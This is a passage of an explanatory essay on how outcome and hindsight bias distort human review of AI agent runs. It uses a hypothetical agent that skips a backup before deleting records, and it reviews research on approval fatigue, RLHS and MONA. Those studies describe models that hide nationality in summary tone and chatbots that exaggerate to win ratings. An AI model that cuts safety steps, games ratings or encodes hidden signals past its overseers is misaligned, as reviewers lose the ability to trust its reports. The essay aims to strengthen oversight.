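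Emerson and Leopold's manuscript is closer to a corrupt success, because the planted errors were in an account of the work and the reviewers already had the result. The comparison is still imperfect, since errors in a trial can make its finding wrong, while a missing backup doesn't make the database any less clean.

The effects of less checking and more lenient rating would compound. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of reviewers who don't know the result notice the missing backup, and 90% of those object to it. The company would then hear about 54% of such runs. If knowing that the run succeeded cut those shares to 30% and 60%, the company would hear about only 18%. Persuading reviewers to ignore the result when they rate a decision would raise this to 27% at most, because the other 70% would still not notice the missing backup.

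An experiment could test separately whether a success makes engineers less likely to notice a fault and whether it makes them more forgiving of one. Engineers would read the database log, with only some of them knowing the result, and list any faults they found. Only then would the researchers point out the missing backup to everyone and ask for a rating. They would compare the lists to measure the first effect and the ratings to measure the second.

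People may well be much more likely to notice a missing backup after a data loss than after a success. Most engineers who lost data would first look for the backup, because they would need it to restore the records. When the work succeeds, nobody needs the backup or has a reason to check whether it exists.

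## How past successes loosen later approval

A reviewer who approves the database job will probably have to approve another like it. If the reviewer missed or forgave the skipped backup, skipping it may become the normal way of doing the job, and the reviewer may also start supervising the agent less. The first approval did no harm because the records are safe, but the risk of serious harm grows as the method is repeated. At a 4% risk each time, the chance of losing data at least once passes 50% with the seventeenth job. For an agent that always makes a backup and does a trial run, the chance over seventeen jobs is 16%.

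### Lucky escapes

A near-miss is an event in which chance helped to prevent a failure. The database job would be a near-miss if the agent had started deleting the wrong customers' records and lost its connection before the changes were saved. Luck plays a smaller part in an ordinary success without a backup, since 96% of such jobs go well.

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission ended in a success, a near-miss or a failure. People rated the manager about as highly after a near-miss as after a success, and significantly lower after a failure. Dillon and Tinsley think organisations lose a chance to learn because nobody asks the manager to explain a near-miss.

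Dillon and Tinsley then tested how people use such information. In one experiment, everyone saw the same data about earlier failures, and their online supplement shows that one group also read a paragraph about near-misses. People who knew about the near-misses were more likely to choose a riskier option.

Taking more risk after near-misses could be sensible if they had taught people that the danger was smaller than it looked. But Dillon and Tinsley found that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. A reviewer might therefore still put the risk of the next database job at 4% but feel comfortable letting the agent go ahead. The reviewer's estimate would show hindsight bias but not this change. Asking which precautions the reviewer would insist on might reveal it.

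What the reviewer learns also depends on what prevented the failure. If a safeguard stopped the wrong deletions, the reviewer has learned that the safeguard works, but if the connection happened to drop, they have learned only that the agent deletes the wrong records.

Foam debris fatally damaged NASA's space shuttle Columbia during its launch in 2003. ScienceBlog reports that foam had come loose and struck the orbiter on at least seven earlier launches without causing a disaster. Those near-misses may look like more obvious warnings now than they did then, but they were still a reason to investigate before the 2003 launch.

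### Coaches after close games

Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell whether someone is reacting to luck or has learned something from the result. A basketball team that loses by 30 points has probably played badly, so its coach has good reason to change the line-up. But a team that loses by one point has played about as well as a team that wins by one.

In *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, Lefgren, Platt and Price (2015) studied coaches in the NBA, the top American basketball league. Price describes the results in Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game*. In data from over 20,000 games, coaches were 17% more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win. Yet teams that won by one point and teams that lost by one point had nearly identical records over the five games before and the five games after. BYU News reports a larger difference, with coaches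 making changes after a quarter of narrow wins and a third of narrow losses, perhaps because it counts more games as narrow.

Coaches also reacted to their opponents' luck with free throws, the unopposed shots a team gets after certain fouls. A coach has almost no control over how many of these the other team scores. When opponents scored 80% of them instead of 70%, coaches were about half a percentage point more likely to change the line-up for the next game. The effect is small, but there would be none if coaches judged only their own team's play.

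In a 2011 version of the paper, which was about American football, Lefgren and colleagues set out a model that explains why near-ties reveal the bias. A coach is using a plan that may be the better of two (state A) or the worse (state B). P is the team's winning margin, which is negative after a loss. If we ignore the possibility that the better plan changes from week to week, a sensible coach applies Bayes' rule:

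odds that the plan is better, after the game = odds before × Pr(P | A) / Pr(P | B)

The margin already includes the result, because a win just means P is above zero. A biased coach counts the result a second time, multiplying the odds by a factor λ > 1 after a win and dividing them by λ after a loss.

Pr(P | A) / Pr(P | B) hardly changes between a one-point loss and a one-point win, so a sensible coach should be about equally confident in the plan after either. The biased coach's odds are λ² times as high after the win as after the loss. If λ is 1.2 and the odds would otherwise be even, this coach keeps the plan after a narrow win, believing there is a 55% chance that it is the better one, and drops it after a narrow loss, when that estimate is 45%.

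A jump at zero is therefore a sign of bias, as long as nothing else changes suddenly there. Pressure from owners and fans might, because they care about wins. A coach who fears being fired may change the line-up after a narrow loss to be seen doing something. The coach could then be judging the plan correctly and responding to other people's outcome bias. An engineer whose manager expects "action" after every failed run is in the same position.

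In the football data, which covered 5,661 games, how often a team chose to pass was more than twice as stable from week to week after a win as after a loss. Coaches changed their attacking plans even when the defence was to blame for the loss. Meier, Flepp and Franck (2023), in *Replication*, later confirmed the NBA result and found the same pattern in women's professional basketball, college basketball and American football, though it had weakened over time in some cases.

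Lefgren and colleagues also describe a 2005 experiment by Ratner and Herbst whose result has fewer other possible explanations. Students chose between two investments, and most picked the one with a clearly higher expected return. Of those who picked it, 23% switched to the worse investment for the second round when their first choice did badly, compared with 2% when it did well.

In the students' case, the original choice was right, so the harm came from abandoning it after bad luck. The opposite harm occurs when an agent's faulty method happens to work and a reviewer keeps it. Platt told BYU News that narrow winners become complacent just as narrow losers overreact. The researchers estimated through modelling that overreacting leads to about one extra loss per team each season.

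### Shots that hit the post

*Fooled by Performance Randomness* (Gauriot and Page, 2019) compares successes and failures that were even more alike. It uses football (soccer) shots that hit the goalpost or crossbar, of which 2,387 went in and 10,679 bounced away. Gauriot and Page compared each goal with misses taken from within 45 cm of the same spot on the pitch, as they explain in The Conversation's *Skill vs luck*, and found no visible difference in the players' skill or performance.

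Sports journalists nevertheless gave the scorers much higher ratings for the match, and coaches gave them more playing time in the next one. The scorers did not play better afterwards, and there was no reason to expect them to.

The journalists' ratings are partly defensible, because a goal helps the team and a match rating may be meant to reflect that. The extra playing time is harder to defend, because the coach was deciding what a player should do next and a few centimetres of luck changed that decision. It is also more like a company giving an agent more freedom.

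Such decisions can also build on one another. Gauriot and Page mention a study of young Dutch researchers in which those who only just qualified for a grant were 50% more likely to become professors than those who only just missed out. The grant itself may have helped them, so this is weaker evidence of bias than the football shots. But an agent that gets more work after an early lucky success will build a longer record, and people may later treat its length as proof of merit.

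### How trust moves after each result

Similar evidence exists for automated advice as well as for coaches and footballers. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) gave 75 people a memory test that involved picking out a picture they had seen before. In each of 40 rounds, participants chose a picture, saw a recommendation from an automated aid, and then made a final choice. They learned whether that choice was right, and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. Depending on the group, the aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time.

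| First choice | Aid's advice | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

The fourth and last rows show outcome bias. In both, the participant first chose the right picture and the aid recommended the wrong one. Participants lowered their trust in the aid by 3.7 points when they kept their choice and were right, and by 5.0 points when they followed the aid and were wrong. The aid made the same mistake in both cases, and only the participant's response to it affected the result.

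In one study, participants were more forgiving of wrong advice when the final result was good. The difference was modest (d = 0.36), and participants weren't randomly assigned to follow or reject the advice. When the advice was right, a good final result did not significantly increase trust, so the bias appeared only in how people treated errors. An engineer who catches an agent's mistake before it does any damage may be similarly forgiving, even though the engineer prevented the damage.

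Wrong advice also changed trust about three times as much as right advice. This isn't necessarily another bias. Someone who has seen an aid give 80 right answers out of 100 would estimate its accuracy at 80%. One more right answer raises that estimate by 0.2 points, and one more wrong answer lowers it by 0.8, four times as much. The more reliable the system, the larger this ratio should be. By the end of the test, average trust was 57, 74 and 82 in the groups whose aid was right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, so participants had clearly learned something about its reliability.

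### Changing the wrong thing

Participants in the memory test found out within seconds whether the advice was good. An agent may make dozens of decisions before anyone knows how the job went, so it is harder to tell which decisions to change. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this problem with a naval game. Their 26 players divided five aircraft between defending their own carrier and attacking the enemy's. One AI adviser advised on defence and another on attack. In each of six games, players made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes and then saw a final score.

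Players who had been taking risks mostly kept their strategy after a good score, while many who had attacked early switched to attacking late after a bad one. But the timing of the attack had relatively little effect on the score. The timing of the defence mattered more, and players often didn't change it or failed to move towards the approach that worked best, which was to send defenders late and a few at a time.

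Parakh and Feigh interpret this as misplaced blame. But they inferred the blame from how people played, and a player might have delayed the attack to keep aircraft in reserve. The sample is also small.

In the game, as often in real work, good results could come from an easy task rather than good advice. The researchers used poorly trained AI in the easiest games, so those games had the worst advisers but still had higher scores. A player who judged the advisers by the score would have trusted the wrong ones. A company can make the same mistake if it tries a careless agent on easy jobs and then gives it harder ones because the easy jobs went well.

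If the database job had lost data on a Sunday night, the company might ban weekend runs and leave the backup optional. The next few jobs would probably succeed anyway, so the ban would seem to have worked.

### How much freedom users give agents

Claude Code users can approve each action or let the agent run without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that more experienced users choose full automatic approval more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions used it in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%, according to the summary in Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. Anthropic interprets this as "a steady accumulation of trust".

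jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy* reports that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, with interruptions rising from 5% of turns to about 9%. So at least some of them were still paying attention and stepping in during a run instead of approving each action beforehand. The figures don't show whether they stepped in at the moments that mattered.

By June 2026, 62% of users had either turned off permission requests at some point or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that can change or delete files. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests turned off. When Claude Code still asked, users accepted 97% of requests, up from the 93% that Resilient Cyber quotes from earlier in the year.

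Most permission requests are harmless, so a high approval rate is not by itself a sign of carelessness. Anthropic tested how people respond to a harmful request by having 1,053 paid testers do programming work and replacing one permission request in each session with an obviously dangerous one. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the dangerous request came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

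A long run of harmless requests seems to make people less likely to notice a dangerous one. But each tester received only one dangerous request, so the comparison is between different people. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. The cause may be tiredness or habit rather than a judgment that the agent had earned their trust. Anthropic calls this "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company was promoting an automated check to replace these requests, so it had an interest in showing that people handle them badly.

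### Learning or bias?

The rise from 20% to over 40% could be reasonable. A person who has used an agent 750 times without a serious failure has good evidence that such failures are rare. If they happened in more than about 0.4% of sessions, the chance of seeing none in 750 would be less than 5%. By the same standard, 50 sessions without a serious failure would rule out only rates above about 6%, so a careful person might give an agent more freedom after 750 sessions than after 50.

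This reasoning applies only to failures the user would have noticed. A clean record is weak evidence about whether the agent skipped backups, as the earlier calculation for twenty successes showed.

The users with 750 sessions are also a selected group. Someone whose agent deleted a project early on may have gone back to approving every action or stopped using the product. Those who remain are luckier than average, and their experience makes the agent seem safer than it is. Anthropic acknowledges that some users may have wanted the agent to be more independent from the start and changed the settings once they knew how. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* lists other possible reasons for the growth in autonomy, including more ambitious tasks and a steadily improving product.

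Outcome bias and these other explanations all predict that automatic approval will rise with experience. To tell them apart, researchers would need successes and failures that differ only by luck, like the shots that hit the post. Outages at an outside service, such as a cloud provider, could provide them. A run may fail because the provider goes down for ten minutes, while a similar run that finishes just before the outage succeeds. The agent has worked equally well in both cases. If only the users whose runs failed went back to approving each action, they would be reacting to luck.

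Deadlines can also be used to test whether past successes loosen later approval. If a company counts a database job as failed when it takes more than 60 minutes, it could compare how much freedom reviewers give agents after 59-minute and 61-minute jobs. It would have to check that agents hadn't skipped steps to finish in time, because a 59-minute job without a backup isn't comparable to a 61-minute job that made one.

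## Judging the process before seeing the result

The most direct remedy for outcome bias and hindsight bias is outcome-blind review. The reviewer judges the agent's steps before learning the result, or without learning it at all, so the result can't sway the judgment. Scientific journals, forensic laboratories and courts use versions of this. More studies have shown that hiding information changes people's judgments than have shown that it makes those judgments more accurate.

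### Journals that accept a study before its results

A registered report is a scientific article that a journal reviews in two stages. The authors first submit their question and a detailed plan. If the reviewers approve, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results, as long as the authors follow the plan. After the study is done, reviewers check only whether the authors followed the plan and interpreted the findings responsibly. The journal Cortex introduced the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals have since adopted it, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*.

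Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, looked at the first hypothesis in each of 152 ordinary psychology articles and 71 registered reports. The results supported the hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the registered reports. Scheel and colleagues think part of the gap comes from journals rejecting negative results and researchers finding false positives. But researchers chose the format themselves and may prefer registered reports for ideas they doubt. A lower share of positive results also doesn't prove that the studies were better.

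The Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021) describes a study in which Courtney Soderberg, Tim Errington and colleagues looked at quality more directly. They asked 353 researchers to review 29 registered reports and 57 similar articles, half of them by the same lead authors. Each reviewer rated a paper on eight criteria before reading the results, seven more after reading them, and four at the end. Registered reports averaged higher on all 19. The advantage was substantial for the rigour of the methods and slight for the novelty of the question. Errington cautioned that studies were not randomly assigned to the two formats.

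If registered reports are better, the reason may not be that reviewers can't see the results. Reviewers also see the plan while the authors can still change it, so they can help fix mistakes as well as object to them. One team wrote in Good Authority that such a review had improved major elements of their experiment, but that they felt bound to the approved plan when they later thought of useful changes.

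For an AI agent, the equivalent of a registered report is a plan that someone approves before the agent starts. Approval doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow the plan, and scientists often don't follow theirs. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* covers an analysis of 92 published brain-recording studies with preregistered plans, some of them registered reports. The researchers fully followed their plan in only 15 of the studies.

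Reviewing a finished study with its results removed is closer to reviewing an agent's finished run. The editors of a political science journal tried this in a special issue that accepted both proposals and completed studies, as one of them explained in Retraction Watch's *We’re blinded by positive results. So what if we removed them?* (2016). BMC Psychology set up a randomised trial of the method. Grant notes in *Reviewing Results-Free Manuscripts* that reviewers in the trial would see neither the results nor the discussion section until the end. Authors interpret their results in the discussion, so the equivalent for an agent is to hide its report as well as the state of the database.

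One experiment tested whether hiding results helps people pick out reliable work. In *Can Results-Blind Selection Improve Science Communication?*, 413 journalists, editors, and journalism teachers and students read summaries of real psychology studies, half of them in versions without the results. Only some of the findings had held up when other scientists repeated the studies. Participants were more interested in reporting the findings that had held up, whether or not they saw the results. Hiding the results showed some potential to reduce their preference for findings that matched their own beliefs. *Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process of Registered Reports* (2026), a survey of the research in psychology, describes the evidence as limited.

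### Evidence before context in forensic laboratories

Learning about the suspect too early can bias forensic examiners. If a handwriting expert studies the suspect's writing first, the expert may find its features in the disputed letter. Under a procedure called linear sequential unmasking, the expert examines the letter and forms an opinion before seeing the suspect's writing. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that a newer version orders all the relevant information, starting with whatever is most objective, most relevant and least likely to bias the examiner. The FBI moved towards a linear approach after it wrongly matched a fingerprint to a man named Mayfield. According to *Biased and Biasing*, it did so partly because an official inquiry had found circular reasoning in the case.

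The bias can be large. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* mentions an experiment in which fingerprint examiners re-examined prints they had already judged, after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. They changed 17% of their earlier judgments. This result is a reason to control what examiners know, but it doesn't measure how much sequential unmasking helps.

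*Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a mathematical model by Bill Thompson in which an examiner who hears irrelevant details and then accepts a weaker match can greatly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person. Thompson was replying to some examiners' objection that context makes them more accurate, since a suspect who has confessed is more likely to be guilty. The court may also hear about the confession separately, and would then count it twice. A reviewer makes a similar mistake by raising the rating of an agent's process because the job succeeded, when the company already records the success elsewhere.

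Sequential unmasking also suggests that a reviewer should read the log of an agent's run before the report. Reading the report first would lead the reviewer to expect certain things in the log, much as seeing the suspect's handwriting first would lead the expert to expect certain things in the letter.

### Trials in two stages

In an ordinary American civil trial, jurors hear about the defendant's conduct and the plaintiff's injuries together. In a two-stage trial, they decide whether the defendant is liable before they hear how serious the injuries were. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* (Peters, 1999) cites a 1963 study in which defendants won 34% of ordinary trials and 56% of two-stage trials. In a later simulation, plaintiffs won 87.5% of ordinary trials and 62.5% of two-stage trials, though winning plaintiffs received more money in the two-stage trials.

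Matt Groebe, writing in The Jury Expert, adapted Kamin and Rachlinski's flood case to compare a two-stage trial with a decision made in advance. Students read one of three versions:

| What students knew | Share who favoured the operator or blamed the town |
|---|---|
| No flood yet, town deciding in advance | 41% |
| Flood had happened, severity unknown | 54% |
| Flood had happened, full damage known | 95% |

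Groebe concludes that the two-stage trial eliminated hindsight bias, because the difference between 41% and 54% was not statistically significant. This conclusion is too strong, since a real difference can fail to reach significance. The three groups also didn't differ significantly in how likely they thought a flood had been. The severity of the damage seems to have changed the verdict without changing the perceived risk, which looks more like outcome bias than hindsight bias.

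Jurors who aren't told about the damage can still imagine it. In a second study, Groebe gave everyone the two-stage version but asked some to imagine the most likely damage and others the most severe. Of the first group, 52% found the town liable, compared with 76% of the second. A reviewer who doesn't know how the database job ended may likewise imagine that it went well, because most jobs do.

Peters points out that a court can delay evidence about an injury but can't hide the injury itself, because there would be no trial without it. A company that sends failed runs to a separate incident team may have the opposite problem, because reviewers can assume that every run in the ordinary queue succeeded. It would have to mix failed runs into that queue to keep reviewers unsure of the outcome.

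None of this shows that verdicts in two-stage trials are more often correct. Peters notes that researchers had not tested whether people estimate risks more accurately before an accident or after it, and people may underestimate risks beforehand. He adds that jurors also have biases that favour defendants, so removing only one that favours plaintiffs could make verdicts worse. Splitting decisions can at least make them more consistent. Shea Adams and Bourgeois (2006), in *Separating Compensatory and Punitive Damage Award Decisions by Trial Bifurcation*, had 59 mock juries hear the same case. When jurors decided on compensation separately from punishment, the compensation varied less between juries.

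Companies can test reviewers' accuracy more easily than courts can, because they can have an agent repeat a job many times on a copy of the database and count how often it loses data. They could then see whether reviewers who didn't know the results were better than those who did at picking out the agents that lose data most often.

### The case for showing consequences first

Some research on training AI models instead favors showing evaluators an outcome before they judge. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give answers that get high ratings. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that people who rate advice as soon as they receive it are partly rating what they expect to happen, and the model can raise those expectations by exaggerating. They propose that a model simulate what the user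 would do next and how it would turn out, and that the evaluator see this before rating the advice. The simulation may be wrong, but the model giving the advice can't influence it through what it tells the user.

They trained shopping chatbots both ways, using a language model in place of the human evaluator. They then tested the chatbots on 200 people who needed products with particular features, such as a television with 8K resolution. Only the chatbot could see the product details, so the shoppers had to ask for them.

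| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after simulated consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Shoppers' rating before learning the result, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Shoppers' rating afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the choice, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

A choice scored −1 if the product lacked the required feature and 0 if the shopper bought nothing. A suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable one.

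This is good evidence that ratings can mislead when they depend on the agent's own claims. The shoppers were like a reviewer who has read only the agent's report, and learning the result corrected their false belief. A reviewer who has the log is in a better position. Rating after the purchase can also reward luck, because a chatbot that claims every television has 8K resolution will sometimes be right, and a satisfied shopper would then rate it highly.

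Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, recommend keeping observed results out of the approval of each step. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a step partly for what follows from it, so an agent can learn early moves that set up a later cheat. MONA trains the agent on the reward for the current step alone:

r_MONA = r_I + r_A

Here r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is the overseer's approval, a forecast of how useful the step will be later. The overseer can put a lot of work into the forecast but must not use what actually happened.

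In one experiment, a model summarised invented loan applications without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected each applicant from the summary. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, it did about as well as it could without using nationality.

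The researchers then gave each summary to a second, fixed model and based approval on whether that model's loan decision was right instead. The hidden signals came back, even though training still rewarded only one step at a time. So the benefit depended on approving summaries because they looked sensible rather than because they led to the right answer.

MONA can't prevent a cheat that takes a single step, and an agent trained with it will rarely learn a brilliant move that its overseer doesn't understand. The language-model experiments had only two steps and used Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is far weaker than current models. Farquhar and colleagues see RLHS as a remedy for misleading a user in a single step. But for future models that exceed human abilities, they think it is safer to keep outcomes out of the feedback and deal with single-step deception in other ways.

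Both papers study what a model learns from ratings, not bias in the people who give them. A reviewer can apply both by judging the steps from the log and then checking the result independently of the agent. A company that uses its approvals to train agents should be especially careful about rewarding a clean database alone, since an agent that skips the backup usually still produces one.

### A procedure for the database job

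The company could review the database job in five steps:

1. Software cuts the log just before the deletion starts, and removes the report and any comments in which the agent judges its own work. The reviewer can see the request, the agent's searches and the deletion command, but not "all checks pass".
2. The reviewer lists any faults, estimates the chance of losing data, and rates the decision to go ahead.
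3. The system saves these answers so that nobody can edit them.
4. The reviewer sees the rest of the log, the report, and the result of a separate check of the database.
5. The reviewer can change the rating but has to give a reason, and the first rating stays on file.

The reason for changing a rating should concern what the agent did or could have known. "Nothing was lost" wouldn't count, because the reviewer already knew that 96% of such jobs go well. A good reason to raise the rating would be finding in the rest of the log that, just before deleting anything, the agent had confirmed that an automatic backup existed. The result can also point to a fault that the reviewer missed. If 300 customers are missing, the reviewer might go back and find that the agent matched records by name alone. That is a good reason to lower the rating, because the agent could have noticed the problem before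 deleting anything.

Accepting the result should be a separate decision. The company can keep the clean database and still require a backup next time.

This procedure comes from other fields and is untested for judging agents. The closest evidence is probably Brownback and Kuhn's dice game, in which some employers set the fine before learning the result, though they didn't have to search a log for the worker's mistakes.

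### Where the procedure breaks down

Reviewers can sometimes infer the result of a step from later entries in a long log. If the agent cleans ten tables in a row, its move to the second suggests that nothing went wrong with the first. The company could cut the log before every risky step, but the reviewer would then have to stop and give a rating each time. Redaction is also imperfect in scientific review. *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers* reports an experiment with 1,200 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, in which removing identifying details made it harder, but not impossible, for reviewers to guess who the applicants were.

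A company can measure such leaks by asking reviewers to guess the result. The test set would need equal numbers of successes and failures, because with the usual mix someone who always guessed "success" would be right 96% of the time. If reviewers guess correctly much more than half the time on the balanced set, they can infer the result from the logs.

The procedure also takes time. If it adds 15 minutes to each review, reviewing 200 jobs a week would take an extra 50 hours. Reviewing a random tenth of them this way would add only five, and the company could also include any job that could do serious harm. Whoever started the agent may already know how the job went, so someone else would usually have to do the first rating.

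Some faults are visible only in the result, as the 300 missing customers might be. A plausible process can persuade people to accept a wrong answer, so a reviewer who never saw the result could approve many false successes.

Anthropic's test with dangerous permission requests showed that not knowing the result doesn't make people read carefully. A reviewer who writes down an early rating might also defend it against good evidence. Peters similarly warns that jurors who vote before discussing a case can become locked into their positions.

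### Correcting ratings afterwards

If reviewers have already seen the results, a company can try to remove the bias from their ratings statistically. Wang, Stelmakh and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Evaluations That Are Biased by Evaluations*, developed a method for cases such as students who rate a course more highly when they get better grades. The analyst only needs to know which outcomes bias ratings upward more, not by how much, for example that an A makes a student at least as generous as a B does. The method looks for the quality scores and biases that best fit the ratings and keep that order. It also limits how much of the ratings it attributes to bias, and sets this limit by testing it on the data.

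Suppose reviewers rate ten runs by each of two agents, giving every success 5 points and every failure 3. One agent succeeds nine times and averages 4.8, while the other succeeds five times and averages 4.0. Removing the two-point effect of the result would make the agents equal. That would be fair if the second agent had been unlucky with network outages, but not if its failures came from careless work. These ratings can't be used to distinguish the two cases, because they depend only on the results. A correction also can't add information about problems reviewers never noticed, such as a missing backup.

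## Making other possible results visible

Reviewers who already know how a job ended can't do an outcome-blind review, but they can still try to consider the other results that could have happened. Psychologists have tested several ways of doing this. In all the experiments below, people judged other people or past events rather than the runs of AI agents, so the versions suggested for the database job are analogies.

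### Listing ways it could have gone otherwise

In 1988 Arkes, Faust and colleagues tested one of these remedies on 194 neuropsychologists, who read a patient's case history with three possible diagnoses. Some estimated the probability of each diagnosis without knowing which was right. Others were told that a particular diagnosis was correct, then estimated the probabilities they would have given without knowing that. Some people in each group also had to write one reason why each diagnosis might be correct. Among those who were told the answer, fewer showed hindsight bias if they had written reasons.

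*Coping with Hindsight Bias in the Field* (Gordon, 2014), a master's thesis that reviews the remedies, rates thinking about alternative results as the most consistently successful mental technique, although it reduces hindsight bias without eliminating it. People apparently have to write the alternatives down, since in Kamin and Rachlinski's mock trial, the judge's request to imagine them had no significant effect. The technique also failed in an experiment with professional judges. *Shared Visual Attention Reduces Hindsight Bias* (Wu, Shimojo and colleagues, 2012) reports that across five studies with 18 questions, thinking about alternatives significantly reduced the bias on ten questions and increased it on two.

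In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker offer an explanation for the increases. They gave 79 students Fischhoff's passage about the war in Nepal and told most of them that one side had won. Some of these students then listed either two or ten ways the other side could have won. Everyone who had been told the outcome estimated how likely they would have thought that outcome beforehand.

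| What students knew and did | Average probability given to the reported winner |
|---|---|
| Read no ending (rated one of the two sides) | 48% |
| Read an ending, listed nothing | 58% |
| Read an ending, asked for two alternatives | 54% |
| Read an ending, asked for ten alternatives | 68% |

The students asked for ten alternatives came up with nearly nine on average, far more than any other group, yet they saw the real ending as more inevitable than the other groups did. Sanna and colleagues think the effort misled them, because people judge how many examples of something exist partly by how easily examples come to mind. Students rated listing ten alternatives as much harder than listing two (a median of 6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3), so those asked for ten may have concluded that the war could hardly have gone differently.

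An earlier experiment by Schwarz and others supports this explanation. People who had to recall twelve occasions when they had been assertive rated themselves as less assertive than people who had to recall six. The pattern reversed when participants could blame the difficulty on music playing in the background. In a later pair of studies about a football game and the 2000 US presidential election, *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, listing twelve alternatives also increased the bias, except among people who attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge.

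The evidence that asking for ten alternatives does harm is stronger than the evidence that asking for two helps, because the difference between 58% and 54% could be due to chance. Journals have also retracted several of Sanna's other papers, so it would be worth having another laboratory repeat this experiment.

For the database job, the review form could include a field for one way the deletion might have lost data. An engineer might write that the agent could have confused two customers with the same name. Writing this may also lead the engineer to consider how the company would have recovered the records, and to notice that there was no backup.

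An experienced engineer who can't think of any way for a job to lose data has some reason to think it was safe. But if a review form requires ten ways, listing them will feel difficult however dangerous the job was. A reviewer who knows little about databases may struggle to think of even one, and should take that as a reason to ask a colleague, not as a sign that the agent was careful.

### Reading both endings

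A company can avoid this problem by supplying the alternative itself. In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń tested this and three other remedies in ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 people. In their main story, a strawberry farmer houses her workers beside a river that flooded two years earlier. This year she expects no flood and spends the flood-protection money on refurbishing their kitchens. In one ending the river stays low, and in the other a sudden storm floods the lodgings and kills a worker and two children.

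People who read only the fatal ending thought a flood had been more likely, and thought the farmer was more negligent and deserved more blame and punishment. The table gives the difference between the average ratings for the two endings, in standard deviations (d).

| What participants did | Gap in blame | Gap in punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Read one ending (first experiment) | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| Read one ending (repeat) | 0.94 | 1.22 |
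| Estimated the risk before learning the ending | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Rated two farmers side by side, one for each ending | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Read both possible endings, then learned which happened | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Read an expert's statement that the risk was 5% | 0.38 | 0.63 |

Compared with the repeat experiment run alongside it, reading both endings roughly halved the gap in blame and cut the gap in punishment by almost two thirds. The ending also no longer significantly affected how likely a flood seemed. When people read both endings of a second story, about a driver who speeds through a usually deserted crossing, the gap in blame was no longer significant, but the gap in punishment was still large (0.91, down from 1.45).

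For reviewers of successful runs, it matters whether people became stricter about the lucky farmer or only milder about the unlucky one. Reading both endings did not significantly change the overall average on most measures, so people may have done both. The evidence is weaker for punishment, where the change in the overall average was close to significant.

The company's software could therefore display a second ending, such as "300 customers' records deleted, no backup to restore them from", next to "12,000 duplicates removed, all checks pass". The second ending should be realistic, because an alarming enough one could make even the careful version of the job, with its 1% risk, look reckless. Groebe's mock jurors became much harsher when they imagined the most severe flood damage.

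Estimating the risk beforehand was less effective. The gaps were somewhat smaller than in the first experiment, but the differences could be due to chance. In any review where people record an early estimate, learn the result and may then revise their rating, the early estimate may do little to steady the later judgment, so the company should keep the early estimate on file and use it.

### Comparing two runs

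Rating two cases side by side can reduce the influence of the result if the cases differ only in how they ended. In *No luck for moral luck*, Kneer and Machery used a story about a mother who leaves her two-year-old son beside a filling bath for five minutes while she answers the phone. In one version he drowns, and in the other he is standing there when she returns. Of the people who read both versions, 89% thought the two mothers acted equally wrongly and 87% blamed them equally. The two mothers' wrongness ratings differed by 0.16 standard deviations in this group, compared with 0.44 among people who read only one version. Some of those who read both may have guessed what the researchers were testing and tried to look consistent.

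Punishment was less affected. Only 64% would have punished the two mothers equally, and when Kneer and Skoczeń asked about the two farmers, 49% would have punished them equally. A reviewer who gives two runs the same rating might still want to restrict only the agent that lost data. The company would have to decide on restrictions separately, for example with a rule that any agent that skips a backup needs approval for its next deletion.

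Comparing two cases can also make outcome bias worse. Sezer, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming the outcome bias*, had participants judge a person who meant to be fair but produced a bad result, a person who acted selfishly but produced a good one, or both together. Participants gave more weight to results when they judged the two together, although the researchers had expected this to draw attention to intentions. This affected whom participants rewarded and punished, and how valuable they thought future dealings with each person would be. In another experiment, people who recommended how to divide funds between investment managers were also more biased when they compared the managers directly.

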